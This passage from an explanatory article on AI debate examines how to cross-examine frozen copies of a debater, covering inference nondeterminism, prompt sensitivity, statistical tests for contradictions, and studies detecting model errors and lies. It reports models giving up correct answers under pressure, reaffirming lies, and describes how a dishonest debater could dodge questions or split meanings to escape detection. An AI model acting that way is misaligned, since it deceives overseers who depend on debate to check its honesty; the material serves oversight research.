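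Those percentages describe models from 2024, but how the answers differed is still relevant to debate. A legal expert read pairs of opposite answers from the same model and found no unsound analysis. The model had weighed the same arguments differently. In a debate on such a question, an honest debater's copies could therefore contradict each other without any of them making a mistake. The examiner also could not easily predict which questions would cause this, because the unstable questions depended mostly on the model. Only 24 were unstable for all three models, about twice as many as chance would produce.

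Expert routing is another possible source of variation. Many large models contain groups of sub-networks called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. If the router scores two experts almost equally, a rounding error could presumably change which one processes the token. Potatmitis and colleagues found as much variation at temperature zero as at 0.7 in several of their tests. They list routing among the possible causes but did not test it. The Qwen model in the Feynman experiment also uses experts, and its output became identical across runs once the kernels no longer depended on batch size, so routing added no variation of its own on that prompt.

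All of these effects can affect a frozen copy, and restoring the copy adds another. The live debater wrote its earlier statements token by token, and the server usually keeps the intermediate results in the KV cache. A copy restored from the saved text has to process that text again in larger chunks, which can change the order in which numbers are added. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, compared these two ways of processing identical text, using the small model Llama 3.1 8B on vLLM, a widely used program for running language models. Only 53 of 384 comparisons matched exactly in the default mode. They compared the raw scores for every possible next token, so a mismatch doesn't necessarily change any words. Still, a copy with the right weights and context can start from slightly different numbers than the live debater.

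### When the model behind the name changes

A provider can also replace the model without telling its users. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) lists these silent updates among the reasons an identical request may get a different answer. An outside examiner would struggle to distinguish an update from ordinary variation. In *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026), researchers gave Claude Opus 5 thirty engineering problems they had made unsolvable. It rejected 23, 26 and 29 of them in three runs, but only 12 in a later run. Two other models hardly changed over the same period. The researchers could not tell whether the provider had altered Opus 5 or whether its answers had always varied more than three runs could show.

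The model labels that services attach to their answers give limited evidence of whether the weights changed between queries. *Ask Again* (2026) analyses about 60,000 answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity, collected in 1,200 groups of repeated queries. The label varied within 101 groups, 97 of them from Gemini. Perplexity gave no labels. Neither a changed label nor an unchanged one proves whether the weights changed.

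Word-for-word repeats made up at most 0.062% of the pairs of answers from any service. Drift was not the main cause of this variation within a single group. Answers collected further apart in time were no less alike than answers collected close together, with correlations between −0.002 and +0.009.

A laboratory that runs debates on its own machines can avoid the problem by storing the weights. If it is also training the debaters, it has to restore the weights from the time of the debate along with the transcript. Anyone who relies on a commercial service has to trust the provider to run the same model for all ten copies.

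### A new wording

A model's answer distribution depends on the exact prompt, and cross-examination rarely keeps the prompt fixed. The examiner writes new questions and rephrases any that are unclear to a copy. Two answers that appear to conflict may therefore come from different prompts.

Early research found large effects from details that would make no difference to a person. *The Paradox of Robustness* (2026) cites *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (2023) for "up to 76% variance" from formatting choices alone. The 2023 paper cites Armen Aghajanyan, who saw scores on the multiple-choice test MMLU rise by 6 to 10 points when he labelled the options "(A)" instead of "A".

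Current models are less fragile, but they still react to some changes. In *Brittlebench* (2026), typos and spacing changes reduced accuracy by several points even in the largest models tested. Claude Opus 4.5 lost about as much accuracy as the open models when individual words were changed or context was added, but padding the prompt had little effect on it.

Careful paraphrasing changes models' answers much less. The five frontier models in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* had paraphrase consistency scores between 0.90 and 1.00, with and without reasoning, which surprised the researchers. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) used 262 reworded prompts to ask four models which of two threatened things they would attend to first. One rewrite, for example, changed the sentence structure and the order of presentation. The models' choices showed no statistically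 reliable change, though the researchers caution that other kinds of rewording might have an effect.

These results are good news for an honest debater facing neutral questions, but they are averages, and an examiner can look for the wording most likely to produce a conflicting answer. Suppose the honest copy gives its true position 95% of the time under nine wordings of a question and 60% of the time under the tenth. The mean is still 91.5%. A dishonest examiner who finds the tenth wording has a 40% chance of getting a conflicting answer on each attempt, and can show the judge only that wording. The 2019 limit of 200 characters allows a great many wordings.

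### What the copy has read

The debate itself can change the answer too. The portrait study mentioned above compared the effect of context with ordinary noise. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its answers on 6.8% of items between two passes when it was shown different examples, and on 1.5% when the prompt was identical. For Qwen3-VL-235B, the figures were 6.9% and 2.0%. The task involved images rather than arguments, but the results show that changing the context can change answers several times as often as resampling does.

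Long conversations can cause larger changes. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) gave 15 models tasks either with complete instructions in one message or with the details spread over several turns. Average performance was 39% lower when the details were spread out. The models became somewhat less able to do the tasks, but most of the drop came from lower reliability. Once a model went wrong, it tended not to recover.

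Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, dispute this explanation. They think the models fail because incomplete instructions lead them to misread what the user wants, and report that a method aimed at this misunderstanding recovers much of the lost performance. If they are right, the 39% figure is weak evidence about debaters, which are told from the start what to argue. The tendency to persist in a mistake could still make a live debater answer differently from its copies. A debater that made a slip in round one still has it in its context in round five, while a copy restored from just before the slip may not repeat it.

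A debater's opponent also tells it throughout the debate that it is wrong. In the FlipFlop experiment from *Are You Sure?* (2023), researchers challenged a model's answer to a question without giving any argument. Some challenges only asked whether the model was sure. In others, the user claimed that a teacher had called the answer wrong, or claimed to have a doctorate in linguistics. The challenges lowered accuracy because models gave up correct answers more often than they corrected wrong ones.

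Actual counterarguments are more likely to change a model's answer, and this still happens with recent models. *Who Flips?* (2026) tested questions that a model had initially answered correctly. Qwen3.5-35B, the most stable model in the test, abandoned 17.5% of its correct answers, while Llama 3.1 8B abandoned 97.3%. Using longer counterarguments changed this rate by at most 10.5 percentage points, far less than the difference between models. GPT-5.1 abandoned 23.4% of its correct answers, and 30.4% when the counterargument was attributed to GPT-5.1 itself.

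Freezing protects a copy from pressure built up over earlier rounds, as it is partly meant to, but not from pressure in the question. "Are you sure?" takes up 13 of the examiner's 200 characters, which leaves room for a short counterargument or an invented authority. If the copy then retracts a correct statement, the examiner has a quote that contradicts the live debater, even though the copy originally used the statement in exactly the same sense as the debater. The judge can't detect this from the answer alone and so needs to see the question too.

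The GPT-5.1 result suggests that the examiner could also trick the copy by telling it that the live debater has since changed its position. The copy can't check this claim, and at least one model yields more readily to arguments it thinks are its own.

A copy's answer may also depend on whether it is told which side to defend. Brown-Cohen and colleagues create their copies by removing the earlier messages of the debate. If this also removes the instruction that assigned the debater its answer, the copy gives the model's own opinion, like the models that Blair-Stanek and Van Durme asked to pick the winner of a lawsuit. When the debater is dishonest, that opinion may well be the correct answer, and the copy would then contradict the debater even if the debater's argument was not ambiguous. The copy could also contradict an honest debater if the model tends to get the question wrong without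 an assigned answer. To test what a debater meant, the experimenter has to keep the assignment in place, even though this gives a dishonest copy a reason to answer strategically.

### What deterministic inference can fix

Engineers can make a model give identical answers to identical prompts, but it then runs more slowly. They can set the temperature to zero to remove the random draws, or fix the seed to make them repeatable. Kernels whose results don't depend on batch size remove the effect of other users' requests. In its own test, Thinking Machines Lab needed 42 seconds to process 1,000 requests this way, compared with 26 seconds in the normal mode. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that a single user who asks for determinism can slow down everyone in the same batch, which cut total output by 56% in one test. It suggests that this slowdown may be why deterministic modes were still used mainly for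 debugging and verification in January 2026.

Newer systems are designed to avoid some of that slowdown. *CoRun* (2026) pads batches so that each stage of the calculation always has the same shape. Most kernels can then keep their faster methods, since they only have to give the same result wherever a request sits in the batch.

Other things besides batch size have to stay fixed. Qin and colleagues tested the deterministic modes of vLLM and its competitor SGLang in September 2026. On Llama 3.1 8B, vLLM's mode passed every test, including the comparison between text the model had just written and the same text restored from a record. On another small model, Gemma 3 4B, vLLM's mode matched in only 5 or 192 of 384 such comparisons, depending on the kernels in use. Their own system, Vosti, passed all 5,488 comparisons across seven models. Frozen copies can be exactly repeatable, but experimenters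 need to check this for their model and software, since a deterministic setting may not cover restored text.

Even perfect repeatability applies to only one prompt. Wang calls fixed seeds and low temperatures "brittle" because they work only on the exact same model. They can also fail when the question is reworded. Suppose a copy answers "only the ice" with a probability of 60% and "ice and air" with a probability of 40%. The software draws a number between 0 and 1 and gives the first answer if the number is below 0.6. With a seed that produces 0.65, the copy answers "ice and air" every time. If a slight rewording raises the probability of "only the ice" to 70%, the same seed produces "only the ice". The copy appears to have changed its position, even though the new wording only made its usual answer more likely.

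If the software had listed the two answers in the opposite order, the same seed would have produced "only the ice" both times. The order doesn't change the model's probabilities, so the apparent consistency depends on an arbitrary detail of the software. *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2025) states more generally that many ways of turning random numbers into answers fit the same answer distribution, so the distribution alone doesn't determine what the model would have output for another prompt.

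Determinism also changes who benefits from cross-examination, because repeating a question always gets the same answer. This protects an honest debater whose copies would otherwise misspeak one time in ten, since an examiner can't ask ten times and quote the slip. It also protects a dishonest debater whose copies would otherwise split 60 to 40 between two meanings, since they now all give the same one. An examiner can get around this in either case by changing a few words of the question, which gives the copy a new prompt and possibly a new answer.

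## Telling a contradiction from sampling noise

A judge who sees two answers from copies of one debater has to decide whether they contradict each other. The judge could wrongly rule against an honest debater because one copy misspoke, or wrongly excuse a dishonest debater whose position really changed.

### Losing on a single quote

Under the simplest rule, a debater loses as soon as the examiner can quote one conflicting answer. Such a quote is almost certain against a dishonest debater, but the same formula also applies to an honest one. Suppose each copy of an honest debater errs independently 5% of the time. The examiner then has at least one conflicting quote after five questions in 23% of debates, and after 20 questions in 64%. The table gives the chance that an honest debater loses under this rule.

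| Honest error rate | 1 question | 5 questions | 10 questions | 20 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1% | 2% |
| 1% | 1% | 5% | 10% | 18% |
| 5% | 5% | 23% | 40% | 64% |

A conflicting quote is also weaker evidence of dishonesty when the examiner has asked more questions. Suppose a dishonest debater's copies conflict with it 60% of the time and an honest debater's copies do so 5% of the time. If the examiner asks one question, the dishonest debater is 12 times as likely to produce a conflict. The dishonest debater is only about four times as likely to produce at least one conflict over five questions, and 1.6 times as likely over 20. A judge who sees the quote but not the number of attempts can't tell how strong the evidence is.

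### Comparing a debater with its partner

A reader commenting on the post by Barnes and colleagues proposed a rule for the version of the game with human partners. Under this rule, one debater asks a yes-or-no question about an earlier round. The opponent and the opponent's partner, who has only the notes up to that round, both answer it. If their answers differ, the opponent loses the debate.

If each of them gives the true position with probability $q$, they differ whenever exactly one of them slips:

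$$P(\text{differ}) = 2q(1-q)$$

If each honest answer is right with probability $q = 0.95$, two people's answers to the same question disagree 9.5% of the time. This is nearly twice the error rate of one person, because a slip by either can cause a disagreement. Over ten questions, an honest team would contradict itself at least once, and so lose, 63% of the time. To bring that down to 5%, each answer would have to be right about 99.7% of the time.

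Its proposer saw obscure questions as the weakness, because honest partners can answer them differently. If each partner is equally likely to say yes or no, they differ half the time, so an honest team asked three such questions would contradict itself and lose in 88% of debates.

Another reader objected that a team could answer "yes" to everything and never disagree. The first reader replied that the answers also feed into the debate, so an examiner who suspects this can word questions to make "yes" help the examiner's side. The objector proposed negating questions at random, so that one partner might be asked "Is the animal a dog?" and the other "Is the animal not a dog?". If a separate coin flip for each partner decides whether to negate the question, a team that always says "yes" will contradict itself on about half the questions, and almost certainly at least once in ten. Random negation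 fails if the team can tell which version is negated, because the partners can then agree to say "yes" to the original and "no" to the negation. It also limits the examiner to questions that are easy to negate.

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes a similar form of cross-examination, in which the debater asks its opponent to commit to whether a proposition is true or false. This makes answers easy to compare but can miss some tricks. In an example from the comments, a player claims to be thinking of a word and changes it whenever the guesser gets close. If the player's notes tell the partner to pretend there is a word, both will say "yes" when asked whether they have one. Asking for the word itself would expose them, because the partner would have to make one up.

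Under the original, untested rule with partners, the accuser wins if their own partner, after reading the whole debate, correctly guesses which of two answers came from the suspect and which from the suspect's partner. The rule doesn't require the two answers to match.

This rule treats random slips more fairly. Suppose the suspect answers "only the ice" with probability $a$ and the suspect's partner does so with probability $b$. The best possible guess is then right with probability

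$$\tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(1 + |a-b|\bigr)$$

An honest debater and its partner have the same answer distribution, so a guess about which of them gave an answer is right half the time, however much their answers vary. If a suspected debater never says "only the ice" and its partner says it 60% of the time, the guess is right 80% of the time.

A debater who makes a groundless accusation still wins half the time. Readers pointed out that a debater whose chance of winning has fallen below 50% should therefore always accuse, even if a wrong guess loses the debate. If the rules allow only one accusation per debate, a dishonest team might use it early so that the honest team can't. One reader called the 50% success rate a fatal flaw and wanted groundless accusations to almost never succeed.

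With language models, the examiner can repeat the guessing game using fresh copies. If the accuser has to guess correctly in at least 15 of 20 games, a groundless accusation succeeds about 2% of the time, and an accusation against the dishonest debater in the example succeeds 80% of the time. The accuser could still win unfairly by recognizing style. A live debater that has read four more rounds may have adopted words from them, which would let the accuser identify it even if its meaning hadn't changed.

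### Counting conflicting answers

A better test is to count how many copies conflict with the live debater and compare the count with a threshold. The examiner fixes the question, the restoration point and the number of copies in advance, then shows the judge the full count. The table illustrates the test for 20 independent copies, with conflict rates of 5% for an honest debater and 60% for a dishonest one.

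| Conflicts needed for a conviction | Honest debater convicted | Dishonest debater missed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64% | under 0.001% |
| 3 | 8% | under 0.001% |
| 5 | 0.3% | 0.03% |
| 7 | 0.003% | 0.6% |
| 9 | under 0.001% | 6% |

Thresholds of five and seven both keep each error below 1%. A threshold of five misses fewer dishonest debaters, but it protects an honest debater less if the examiner can ask many questions. At a threshold of seven, an honest debater asked a thousand questions would have about a 3% chance of failing at least one.

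These low error rates depend on knowing how often honest copies conflict. If they conflict 20% of the time on a difficult point, a threshold of seven conflicts wrongly flags an honest debater in 9% of cases. If they conflict 30% of the time, that rises to 39%. In the legal study by Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, sound analyses of the same case reached opposite verdicts, so conflict rates this high can occur without dishonesty.

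A threshold also helps evasive debaters. If a dishonest debater's copies dodge most questions and contradict it only 10% of the time, the debater has a 0.2% chance of reaching seven conflicts out of 20. The examiner therefore has to report dodges separately.

Comparing two sets of answers from the same debater is one way to avoid needing the honest error rate. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, developed a general test for whether changing a prompt changes a model's answers. They reject the common practice of asking once before the change and once after it, because the two answers may differ by chance.

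1. Collect several answers to the original prompt and the same number to the changed one.
2. Score how similar the answers to the original prompt are to each other, and how similar they are to the answers to the changed prompt.
3. Measure the gap between these two collections of scores.
4. Pool all the answers, split them at random into two new sets, and measure the gap again. Repeat this many times.

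If random splits rarely produce a gap as large as the real one, the change in the prompt probably mattered.

An examiner could apply this to a debate by restoring 20 copies of the debater from round two and 20 from its current state in round five, then asking them all the same question. Suppose 19 of the current copies take "the iceberg" to include the air, but only 8 of the earlier copies do. Randomly splitting the 40 answers into two groups of 20 would produce a gap at least that large about once in 2,300 tries. If an honest debater is undecided between the two readings, the counts might be 11 and 9, and random splits would produce at least that gap three times out of four.

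The comparison detects whether the later rounds changed the answers, so it misses a dishonest debater whose copies split 60 to 40 both before and after those rounds. The simple count may catch that debater. A detected change also doesn't prove bad faith, since an honest debater can give way to pressure.

Rauba and colleagues tried their test mainly on models that are now old. On a healthcare question, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 showed no significant change when told to act as a doctor or in another medical role, but they did in five of eight cases when given roles such as a comedian or a child. Some smaller models changed significantly even for medical roles. Changes were also harder to detect in longer contexts, which is a drawback for debates with many rounds. The researchers describe the work as conceptual and call for stronger evidence.

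Testing many questions again risks mistaking noise for a contradiction, because ten tests with a 5% false-alarm rate produce at least one false alarm 40% of the time. Rauba and colleagues recommend the standard correction of dividing the permitted error rate by the number of tests (0.5% each for ten tests) and collecting more samples so that real changes remain detectable. The number of tests has to include every question the examiner asked but decided not to show.

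Deviations too small to notice individually can also add up over many questions. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, study a debate where one side reports a probability at each step and the other can challenge it. They let the challenger also examine the average deviation over a window of recent rounds. Random errors tend to cancel out but a steady bias doesn't, so a window of 100 rounds can reveal a bias about ten times smaller than a single round can. They prove that an unbiased debater with a true claim still wins at least three fifths of the time, while one with a large enough steady bias wins at most 1 time in 150. The verifier has to check more rounds. The proof also covers only a constant bias, and a debater that pushed upwards in half the rounds and downwards in the others would keep the average near zero.

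### When the samples share a mistake

The error rates in the threshold table assume that the 20 copies err independently, but copies that receive the same question also receive any misleading phrase in it. In an extreme case, one wording in 20 makes every honest copy answer wrongly and the other 19 never do. The average error rate is still 5%, but 20 answers to one wording contain no more information than a single answer. An examiner who used the bad wording would get 20 conflicts out of 20.

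Less extreme cases fall between this and full independence. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) derives the loss for repeated answers from a model. If each of $n$ answers conflicts with probability $s$, and any two answers have correlation $r$, the variance of the number of conflicts $K$ is

$$\operatorname{Var}(K) = n\,s(1-s)\,\bigl[1+(n-1)r\bigr]$$

The part outside the brackets is the variance of $n$ independent answers. Each answer also shares some of its variation with the $n-1$ others, which adds the term $(n-1)r$. Dividing $n$ by the bracket gives the number of independent answers that would carry as much information:

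$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

For 20 answers with $r = 0.3$, this is about 3. The effective number can never exceed $1/r$, so even a thousand answers to the same wording would be worth only 3.3. Spreading the same 20 answers over several wordings works much better, provided the wordings don't share their own mistakes:

| Wordings | Answers to each | Effective number of answers |
|---|---|---|
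| 1 | 20 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 10 | 5.4 |
| 5 | 4 | 10.5 |
| 10 | 2 | 15.4 |
| 20 | 1 | 20 |

Running the threshold test as if there were exactly three answers would be a mistake. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calls this kind of substitution a first-order heuristic, because the formula describes only the variance. The paper recommends the beta-binomial distribution, in which the error rate varies from one prompt to another. In the running example, with all 20 answers to one wording and $r = 0.3$, that distribution raises the chance of convicting an honest debater from 0.003% to about 5%, and the chance of missing the dishonest debater from 0.6% to about 21%.

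Some studies have measured correlations about this large or larger. *Who Gets Named* (2026), which examined when language models name individual people, averaged 20 answers per prompt, with a correlation of 0.258 between answers to the same prompt. Its 2,400 answers therefore carried as much information as 407 independent ones. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found correlations between 0.50 and 0.93 when models rated each item ten times. Ten ratings therefore carried as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones, and doubling the number of ratings hardly helped.

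Neither study shows how strongly a debater's copies would share errors caused by wording. The prompts and items differed in subject or difficulty as well as wording, and those differences also make answers to the same prompt resemble each other. To estimate $r$ for cross-examination, researchers would need to word one question many ways and collect several answers to each version.

The examiner shouldn't choose the versions of a question, because a dishonest examiner would choose misleading ones. A separate model could write a pool of rephrasings, and the software could draw from it at random. The judge could then see the number of conflicts for each wording as well as the total. Seven conflicts spread over seven wordings are much stronger evidence of a contradiction than seven from one wording, which suggest a problem with that version of the question. But rephrasings written by one model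 may share assumptions, so 20 of them can provide less evidence than 20 independent questions.

### Deciding whether two answers mean the same

All of these counts rely on someone deciding whether two answers conflict. Comparing the text directly would treat "dog" and "canine" as a contradiction. One reader who commented on the rule with partners defended the guessing game for this reason. The accuser's partner can tell the two answers apart only if their difference is informative, so the game should not flag "dog" and "canine" when the difference is irrelevant but can still detect it when it matters. The two words would not be equivalent in an argument about whether a wolf counts.

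A useful standard for cross-examination is to count two answers as contradictory when swapping one for the other would change which objection succeeds. In the prime-counting debate, one copy might give the upper group as 6 to 10 and another as 6 to 9. Since 7 is the only prime in either range, the same objection succeeds against both answers. An answer that started the group at 5 would contradict them, because it would move the error to another part of the argument.

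The wording of the question can also prevent much of the difficulty. Asking a copy to restate "between 5 and 10" in mathematical notation leaves few ways to express the same range. The question must also specify the exact place in the argument. Another reader gives the example of an honest debater that uses $x$ for 4 in one line and for 2 in another because it squared the value in between. The answers "4" and "2" conflict only if both refer to the same line.

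Software can compare free-form answers by their embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. Rauba and colleagues use this method so that "Targeted radiation therapy is suggested" and "We suggest targeted radiation therapy" count as similar. They found that measures based on shared words are too sensitive to small changes, but that their own results depend on which embedding they use. Contradictory debate answers may differ only by a "not", and if an embedding places "includes 5" close to "does not include 5", the test will miss the contradiction.

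Another option is to ask a model whether one answer contradicts the other. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine models from seven families on ChaosNLI, a collection of sentence pairs that many people have labelled. The models judged whether the first sentence in each pair implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Their errors overlapped so much that nine votes were worth about two independent ones. By the formula above, that corresponds to a correlation of about 0.44, at which even an unlimited number of similar judges would be worth fewer than 2.5 independent votes. A panel of models may therefore wrongly agree that two honest answers conflict.

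Human judges might make different mistakes from models, but there is little reason to expect them to be reliable on unfamiliar subjects. In the 2019 physics debates, honest debaters often failed to make clear to judges that the meaning of "the iceberg" had shifted. This is weak evidence about cross-examination, because those judges had to follow the shift through an argument, which is much harder than comparing two quoted answers to one question.

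### Questions with several correct answers

Two answers can mean different things and both be correct. Holland and colleagues give the example of a program that checks the entries of a long list at random and returns the first marked one it finds. It never gives a wrong answer, but if 100 entries are marked, two runs will return different ones 99% of the time.

The judge should therefore ask whether both answers could be true together. A debater can answer "entry 17 is marked" once and "entry 52 is marked" another time without contradicting itself, because both entries may be marked. The examiner can also ask whether entry 17 is marked, a question with only one correct answer. Asking about a single point doesn't help in the colouring problem, because the answer depends on which valid colouring the copy has chosen.

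Even a reliable difference in frequencies doesn't show that any of the answers are false. In a variation on the search, Holland and colleagues let the program check one half of the list slightly more often than the other. Every entry it returns is still marked, but more of them come from that half. If a debater's copies checked one half more often in round two and the other in round five, comparing the two sets of answers would correctly detect a change, even though every answer was true.

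## What inconsistent answers reveal about error and lying

Even after a judge has ruled out noise, a contradiction between a debater's answers could come from a lie, an honest mistake or a guess. Most of the evidence for telling these apart comes from experiments outside debate, in which researchers question a model many times and compare its answers with the truth.

### What a contradiction proves

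When a model's answers contradict each other, at least one is wrong, even if nobody can check them individually. The contradiction doesn't reveal which. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) gives the example of a model that puts Argentina's chance of winning the World Cup at 50%. The model should then put the team's chance of surviving the group stage at 50% or more, and if it doesn't, it has made at least one bad forecast.

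They applied such rules to chess, forecasting and legal decisions. Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays far better than any human, rates positions from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win). Rotating or mirroring a board without pawns doesn't change who is winning, but it changed Leela's rating by more than 0.25 in 0.6% of 200,000 random positions. GPT-3.5 denied bail to 78 of 1,560 suspects but would have granted it if their criminal records had been worse.

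The forecasts broke the rules much more often. The table shows how often two old models broke each rule by more than 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Rule | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| The chances of an event and its opposite add up to 100% | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Rewording a question doesn't change the forecast | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Sports records and running totals only move one way over time | 42.0% | 16.0% |
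| Conditional probabilities obey Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% |

Fluri and colleagues asked models the same question four times without rewording it and found that chance explained less than 20% of the large inconsistencies. The models contradicted themselves even though nobody had asked them to deceive anyone, so a contradiction proves an error but is weak evidence of a lie. The error may also be irrelevant to the debate. For example, ratings of 0.4 and 0.7 for a board and its mirror image contradict each other, but both favour the same player.

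### Guesses that scatter

A model that has learned a fact well puts most of its probability on that fact, so its copies agree. If it hasn't learned the fact well, it usually still writes something plausible, but the details vary from copy to copy. Several methods use this variation to find errors.

Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, had GPT-3 write 238 Wikipedia-style passages, mostly about people, and then 20 more versions of each at temperature 1. In the best version of their method, ChatGPT judged whether each new version supported each original sentence. More "no" answers marked a sentence as more likely to be wrong. People had checked all 1,908 original sentences and found errors in 73% of them.

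The researchers measured precision, the share of flagged sentences that contained errors, and averaged it over stricter and looser thresholds for flagging. Their method scored 93.4%, compared with 73.0% for random guessing and 87.5% for the best method based on GPT-3's own token probabilities. When they used agreement to pick out true sentences instead, the score was 67.1%, so on average about a third of the sentences picked as true contained an error. A single sentence can also mix true and false details, so a successor, *FactSelfCheck* (2025), compares the samples fact by fact.

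Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, first group answers by meaning. Two answers belong to the same group if each implies the other. If $P(c)$ is the probability of group $c$, the semantic entropy is

$$H = -\sum_c P(c)\,\ln P(c)$$

If ten copies all give answers with the same meaning, the entropy is 0. If their answers split 6 to 4 between two meanings, it is 0.67, and if all ten answers mean different things, it is 2.3.

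Farquhar and colleagues collected ten answers to each question from models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Semantic entropy, which measures how much the answers vary in meaning, was higher for a wrong answer than for a right one 79% of the time. Guessing would score 50% on this measure, called AUROC. Entropy calculated from the exact wording scored 69%, and asking the model whether its answer was true scored 70%. The researchers were looking for confabulations, which they define as answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. They exclude misconceptions that a model has learned from its training data and lies that it tells to earn a reward.

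In *LM vs LM*, Cohen, Hamri and colleagues (2023) came closer to cross-examination by having a second model ask the questions. The examiner reads a claim, questions the model that made it, asks follow-up questions for up to five turns and then decides whether the claim is correct. In the stronger version, it conducts three examinations and takes the majority verdict. The table shows how many of ChatGPT's false claims on four sets of factual questions each method caught, with ChatGPT also as the examiner.

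| Collection | Asking "Are you sure?" | Letting the model answer "I don't know" | Three examinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAMA | 25.2% | 52.4% | 75.8% |
| TriviaQA | 17.9% | 66.5% | 80.8% |
| Natural Questions | 29.1% | 60.7% | 76.1% |
| PopQA | 35.7% | 61.1% | 84.0% |

Between 82% and 87% of the claims that the examiner rejected after three examinations were false. When GPT-3 played both roles, leaving out follow-up questions reduced the share of false claims caught by roughly 6 to 10 percentage points.

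These results don't fully isolate the effect of contradictions. The examiner can also reject a claim based on its own knowledge, and examinations without a clear verdict, about 15% of ChatGPT's, counted as rejections. The examinee also had its earlier answers in its context, so it was more like a live debater than a set of frozen copies. It could have used those answers to stay consistent, but it had no incentive to, since it gained nothing by winning.

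### Mistakes that every copy repeats

In the same experiment, the examiner sometimes accepted false claims after questioning. In one example, ChatGPT or GPT-3 claimed that an octahedron has eight corners (it has six) and repeated the number under questioning. Cohen and colleagues checked a small sample of the accepted false claims and found that the examinee had also given wrong intermediate answers in about 80% of them. They suggest that the model may have learned a set of false facts that fit together.

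Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call an error self-consistent if the model's answer at temperature zero is wrong and 15 further samples at temperature 0.5 all mean the same thing. Semantic entropy is almost useless for detecting such errors. For Llama 3.1 8B on a set of science questions, its AUROC was 88% on errors that varied between samples but only 46% on self-consistent ones. A score below 50% isn't surprising, because self-consistent errors by definition don't vary between samples, while some correct answers do.

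Across nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, the larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors than the smaller ones, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more.

Training models to reason may make the remaining errors more alike. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested two Qwen3 models that can answer with or without a chain of reasoning, using the same weights. He collected eight answers to each problem and calculated the chance that two randomly chosen wrong answers would be identical:

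$$C = \sum_a \frac{n_a(n_a-1)}{n(n-1)}$$

Here $n$ is the number of wrong answers to a problem and $n_a$ is the number of those that give answer $a$. If eight wrong answers split 6 to 2, $C$ is 57%, so an examiner who questions two copies that are both wrong hears different answers 43% of the time.

Reasoning raised $C$ in all ten comparisons. On MATH-500, it rose from 30% to 49% for the larger model, so an examiner would find two of its wrong answers in conflict 51% of the time instead of 70%. The effect remained when Althoubi compared only problems that the model often got wrong in both modes. Reasoning also made errors much less common, which should help honest debaters, but the remaining errors are harder to expose by asking again.

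Althoubi also cites a 2026 study by Ding in which GPT-4.1 was wrong on 48% of the difficult science questions where over 80% of its answers agreed. That figure is less certain than it looks, because students collected the answers without recording the exact model version. In some cases, the answers also agreed on an option's position in the list rather than its content.

A different model may be better at finding these errors. When Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same one only 9.6% of the time. Tan and colleagues improved error detection by adding evidence from a second model's internal state. These results are an argument against Irving and colleagues' suggestion to give both debaters the same weights. Two copies of one model are likely to share its misconceptions, and an honest debater can't attack a mistake it doesn't recognize.

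### Correct answers that vary

Disagreement can also make a correct answer look wrong. When asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, a model answered "1 October 1998" in some samples and "1998" in others. Farquhar and colleagues report that their method put these answers in separate groups and wrongly flagged the answer as a confabulation. A debate judge could make the same mistake if one copy of a debater is more precise than another.

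Inconsistency is even harder to interpret when a question has several correct answers. Bartsch, Jorgensen and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Consistency of Large Language Models under Ambiguity*, found that models usually settled on one of the correct answers but still gave significant probability to the others. Ten copies of a model may therefore agree because one correct answer is the most probable, and an eleventh may give a different answer that is also correct.

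The results of *LM vs LM* also allow a rough estimate of how often the examiner rejects a correct claim. ChatGPT's claims were correct 77.2% of the time on TriviaQA and 45.6% of the time on PopQA, which includes many obscure facts. Given these rates, the share of false claims caught, and the examiner's precision, the examiner wrongly rejected about 4% of correct claims on TriviaQA and 15% on PopQA. In the researchers' small sample of wrongly rejected claims, the examinee had got an intermediate question wrong in 45% of cases. An honest debater who is right about the main question can likewise lose by getting a detail wrong.

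### Lies that hold together

A false answer is a lie only if the speaker knows it is false, so researchers need evidence of what a model knows. Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *How to Catch an AI Liar*, used only questions that a model answered correctly under normal conditions. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) instead follows a complicated question with a simpler one that depends on the same missing link, and treats a conflict between the two answers as a sign of deception. However, a model that loses track of the longer question would produce the same conflict.

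Asking a model directly about its lie often produces another lie. Pacchiardi and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 reaffirmed its lies in response to more than 80% of follow-up questions, without being told to. It never admitted to lying when they asked, "Did you just lie?" Copies of a lying model that have the lie in their context may therefore all defend the same lie.

The researchers had more success with questions unrelated to the lie. They wrote 48 yes-or-no questions, some deliberately meaningless, and reset the model to the moment just after the suspected lie before asking each one, which is the same as questioning frozen copies. A simple statistical classifier then learned which patterns of answers tended to follow a lie, without checking for contradictions.

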